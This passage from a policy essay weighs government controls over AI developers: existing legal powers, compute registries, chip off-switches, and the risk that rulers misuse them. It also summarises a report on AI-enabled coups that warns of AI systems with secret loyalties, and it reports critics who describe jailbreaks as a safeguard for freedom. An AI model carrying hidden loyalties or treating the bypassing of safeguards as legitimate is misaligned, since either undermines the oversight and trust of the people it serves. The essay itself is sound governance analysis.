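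Bostrom treats the hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing, whose weight depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not claim that it outweighs the danger of despotism. It supports only a power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as mass murder, and not one that officials can use against a company for criticizing them. He also suggests starting with narrow measures, such as customer checks by biotechnology suppliers, which are close to what Howard proposes.

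Thierer replies that mass surveillance might fail to prevent the catastrophe and would open the way to highly repressive government. He quotes Tabarrok's remark that global totalitarianism "is its own existential risk."

Compute controls also fit Bostrom's scenario badly. If a dangerous model can run on a few ordinary machines, checks at large data centers won't stop 8,000 people from using copies of it. If it needs a large data center, individuals can't use it without a provider's help, and the world is less vulnerable than the scenario supposes. Compute controls are most useful while a dangerous ability exists but is still expensive. They could give hospitals time to repair their software, or governments time to secure the DNA printers.

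### The case for legislating over existing powers

The Center for American Progress believes the Trump administration has already created a licensing system without a statute. Refusing to build new controls would leave that system in place. The Center wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any restriction would require public disclosure and court review, and Congress might be able to override it. These limits would apply whichever law officials used to restrict a model.

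The existing powers are considerable. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 legal survey, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, describes the main ones.

| Power | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Requiring a license for foreign access, immediately and by private letter | Generally can't reach software that the developer has published, or purely American use |
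| Defense Production Act | Demanding information, putting government orders first, and perhaps allocating chips | Presidents have used it mainly to increase production, and none has used the allocation power since the Cold War |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Regulating or blocking dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad, and the law exempts "informational materials" |
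| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Possibly closing or seizing computers and data centers in a war or emergency | It covers devices that emit radio waves and could aid navigation, and courts might not extend it to AI |
| Procurement | Setting conditions for companies that sell to the government | A company can escape by giving up government business |
| Consumer protection law | Demanding confidential records and suing over unfair or deceptive practices | It suits fraud and poor security better than weapons development |

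The Institute for Law & AI concludes that these powers don't amount to a full licensing system, which would require new legislation. That limit gives a single company less protection, because a hostile official needs only one power that applies to it. The FTC has already reached settlements that made companies delete AI models they had built with illegally collected data. The institute also thinks the government could bar its contractors from dealing with AI companies that ignored the government's safety conditions, and that courts would probably allow it. A more careful official than Hegseth might write a boycott like his into the procurement rules.

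The Defense Production Act could do more damage still, because in theory the government could use it to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions. The institute considers this unlikely because it would be a more aggressive use of the law than any before. But Hegseth threatened to use the law to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two limits. That would also have been a new use, and the threat shows that some officials are willing to test the law's boundaries.

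Legislation could backfire by giving officials a stronger legal basis for repurposing the controls. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. If a statute let the Commerce Secretary block AI models, developers could no longer argue that Congress had not authorized such an order.

A congressional override would be a weak safeguard. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Disclosure and court review offer more protection, as long as they also apply to the older powers. The FRONTIER Act's July text only partly ensures that they do.

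### What a registry or an off-switch would add

| | Order under existing law | Compute registry | Off-switch in each chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, if the company obeys | Saves time in finding a company's suppliers | Days or weeks with expiring licenses, even if the company resists |
| Precision | Can name a single model | Shows which sites and suppliers matter most | Can stop particular chips, but not one model running on them |
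| Secrecy | The company receives an order that it can challenge | Officials can search the records without telling the company | Officials can leave a renewal unsigned and blame a backlog |
| Who could refuse | Agency staff, the developer and its suppliers | Whoever controls access to the records | Whoever holds the signing key |

An off-switch would add little speed or precision against a company that obeys the law. Lutnick's letter took two named models offline the same night. A chip with a 30-day license could take weeks to stop, and stopping it would interrupt any harmless work it was doing.

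The government would gain more in secrecy. In both 2026 disputes, Anthropic had official documents it could challenge, but an official who fails to renew a license might create none. Publishing renewal times would remove much of this secrecy, but searches of a registry might stay hidden unless the law required a log of them.

The largest power these controls would add is the ability to act without the cooperation of people who might refuse. Government orders usually work because people obey them, and people are more likely to resist an order they think is illegal. Anthropic kept its computing power from Amazon and Google despite Hegseth's boycott. If the chips had had an off-switch, an official who controlled the signing key could have cut off that computing power without either supplier's help. The staff who signed the renewals could still have objected, but replacing one small office is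 easier than persuading two of the world's largest companies.

This is also a central concern of a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization in Oxford. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and any of them might refuse. AI that could do their work would weaken that check. The report warns of AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup. An off-switch could help a ruler gain exclusive access by shutting down everyone else's advanced AI.

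Forethought recommends closer government oversight of AI developers, since a company's executives could also try to seize power. It wants technical experts to work for the legislature as well as the executive branch. It says governments should forbid the use of official AI systems for partisan ends, buy military AI from several suppliers, and prevent any one person from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought also advises against merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A registry that legislators could inspect would fit this advice, but an off-switch under the president's sole control would not.

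### What refraining might cost

The first drawback of not building the controls is the misuse they would have prevented, which nobody has measured. The amount could be small for abilities that spread quickly, if Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. But a 90-day delay could still matter a great deal to a bank that needs to repair a security flaw.

Not building the controls would also leave large companies with less supervision. Howard fears that licensing would entrench them, but the cost of computing already keeps most competitors out. If governments can't inspect the leading developers, company executives alone decide which abilities to build and who gets them first. Antitrust law and mandatory disclosure could reduce this power without a way to disable chips remotely, so corporate power is a better argument for oversight than for control of the chips.

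The third cost is that governments may improvise after a crisis. The Cairo Review predicts that this will produce soft nationalization, in which a government controls a company's important decisions but private shareholders still own it. The essay names four developments that could push Washington further: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials hear about too late, the armed forces' dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. It says cloud providers could become informal regulators, as Amazon's part in the Fable 5 dispute suggests. The government might also buy shares in AI companies, an idea that interested Trump in June, after his administration had taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. None of these steps requires a registry or a new kind of chip.

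Laws written in a panic can last a long time. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001. Officials later used one section to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never allowed it. This is a good reason to write rules before an emergency, but the extra time helps only if lawmakers use it to consider how a later government might misuse the rules. In 2026, officials used export-control and supply-chain laws against Anthropic, and Congress had passed those laws without any comparable emergency.

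### A similar dispute over alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, raises much the same question. Ball and Hackemann argue that its methods also give governments and companies a "censor's toolkit." A method that teaches a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also teach it to refuse questions about a massacre. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to test models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the models must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

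Private owners can also alter what a model says. After Elon Musk objected to some answers from his company's model, Grok, changes to its hidden instructions apparently shifted its political tone. Such instructions are easy to change and affect behavior only superficially. Removing facts from the training data takes far more money and skill, but it has a deeper effect because the model never learns them.

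Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because poorly aligned models can hurt their users or help terrorists, and the danger grows as AI acts with less supervision. They recommend outside audits, better tests for censorship, public education, and competition among models. They also discuss critics who would end alignment research. These critics might argue that AI companies shouldn't police their users, since nobody requires Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous content. On this view, jailbreaks are a safeguard for freedom, like the software that people in repressive countries use to get around internet censorship.

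Others think the danger is exaggerated, because governments that want to censor AI can ban foreign models, as China has done, and democracies have courts and constitutions to prevent abuse. The point about bans has the same weakness as the similar argument that an off-switch adds little to existing powers. People can see that a model has been banned, but they may not suspect that one they use is leaving out facts.

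The case for refraining is stronger for off-switches than for alignment research. Every major chatbot already relies on alignment methods, and developers need them to make a useful product, whereas chips work without an off-switch. Competition is also a better remedy for biased models than for locked chips, because a user can change chatbots in a minute, while a developer has very few places to buy 100,000 advanced chips.

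### The estimate that decides the matter

A rough calculation shows where the disagreement lies. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic misuse of AI in the next ten years is 2 percent, that an off-switch would prevent a quarter of such catastrophes, and that each would do 100 units of harm. The expected benefit is

0.02 × 0.25 × 100 = 0.5 units

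Suppose also that the off-switch raises the chance that officials will seriously abuse their power over a developer from 40 to 50 percent, and that such abuse does 1 unit of harm. The off-switch then adds 0.1 units of expected harm, which leaves a net benefit of 0.4. Only the 10-point increase counts against the off-switch, because the 40 percent risk would exist without it.

Permanent authoritarian rule can reverse the result even if it is very unlikely. The table assumes that it would do 1,000 units of harm.

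| Chance of permanent authoritarian rule added by the off-switch | Added cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | Benefit of 0.39 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | Benefit of 0.3 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.4 | No difference |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | Loss of 0.6 |

The answer therefore depends on whether the off-switch adds more or less than 1 chance in 2,500 of permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thought such rule only as bad as the catastrophe would put the limit at 1 in 250. If the off-switch prevented 5 percent of catastrophes instead of 25, its benefit would only just offset the harm from ordinary abuse, and any added chance of permanent authoritarian rule would be reason enough not to build it. Past smuggling and cyberattacks can inform an estimate of the share prevented. But there is no record of AI-enabled dictatorships from which to estimate the added chance of permanent authoritarian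 rule, and reasonable people could differ about it a hundredfold.

An off-switch could plausibly add to that chance because it would let a ruler cut off computing power without relying on suppliers, who might refuse. A registry would add much less, since the ruler would still need people to cut off the power. A registry would also prevent fewer catastrophes than an off-switch, so it would be worth building only if it were cheap and hard to misuse.

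If a statute limiting existing powers cut the chance of ordinary abuse from 40 to 20 percent, it would save 0.2 units even if Congress never authorized an off-switch.
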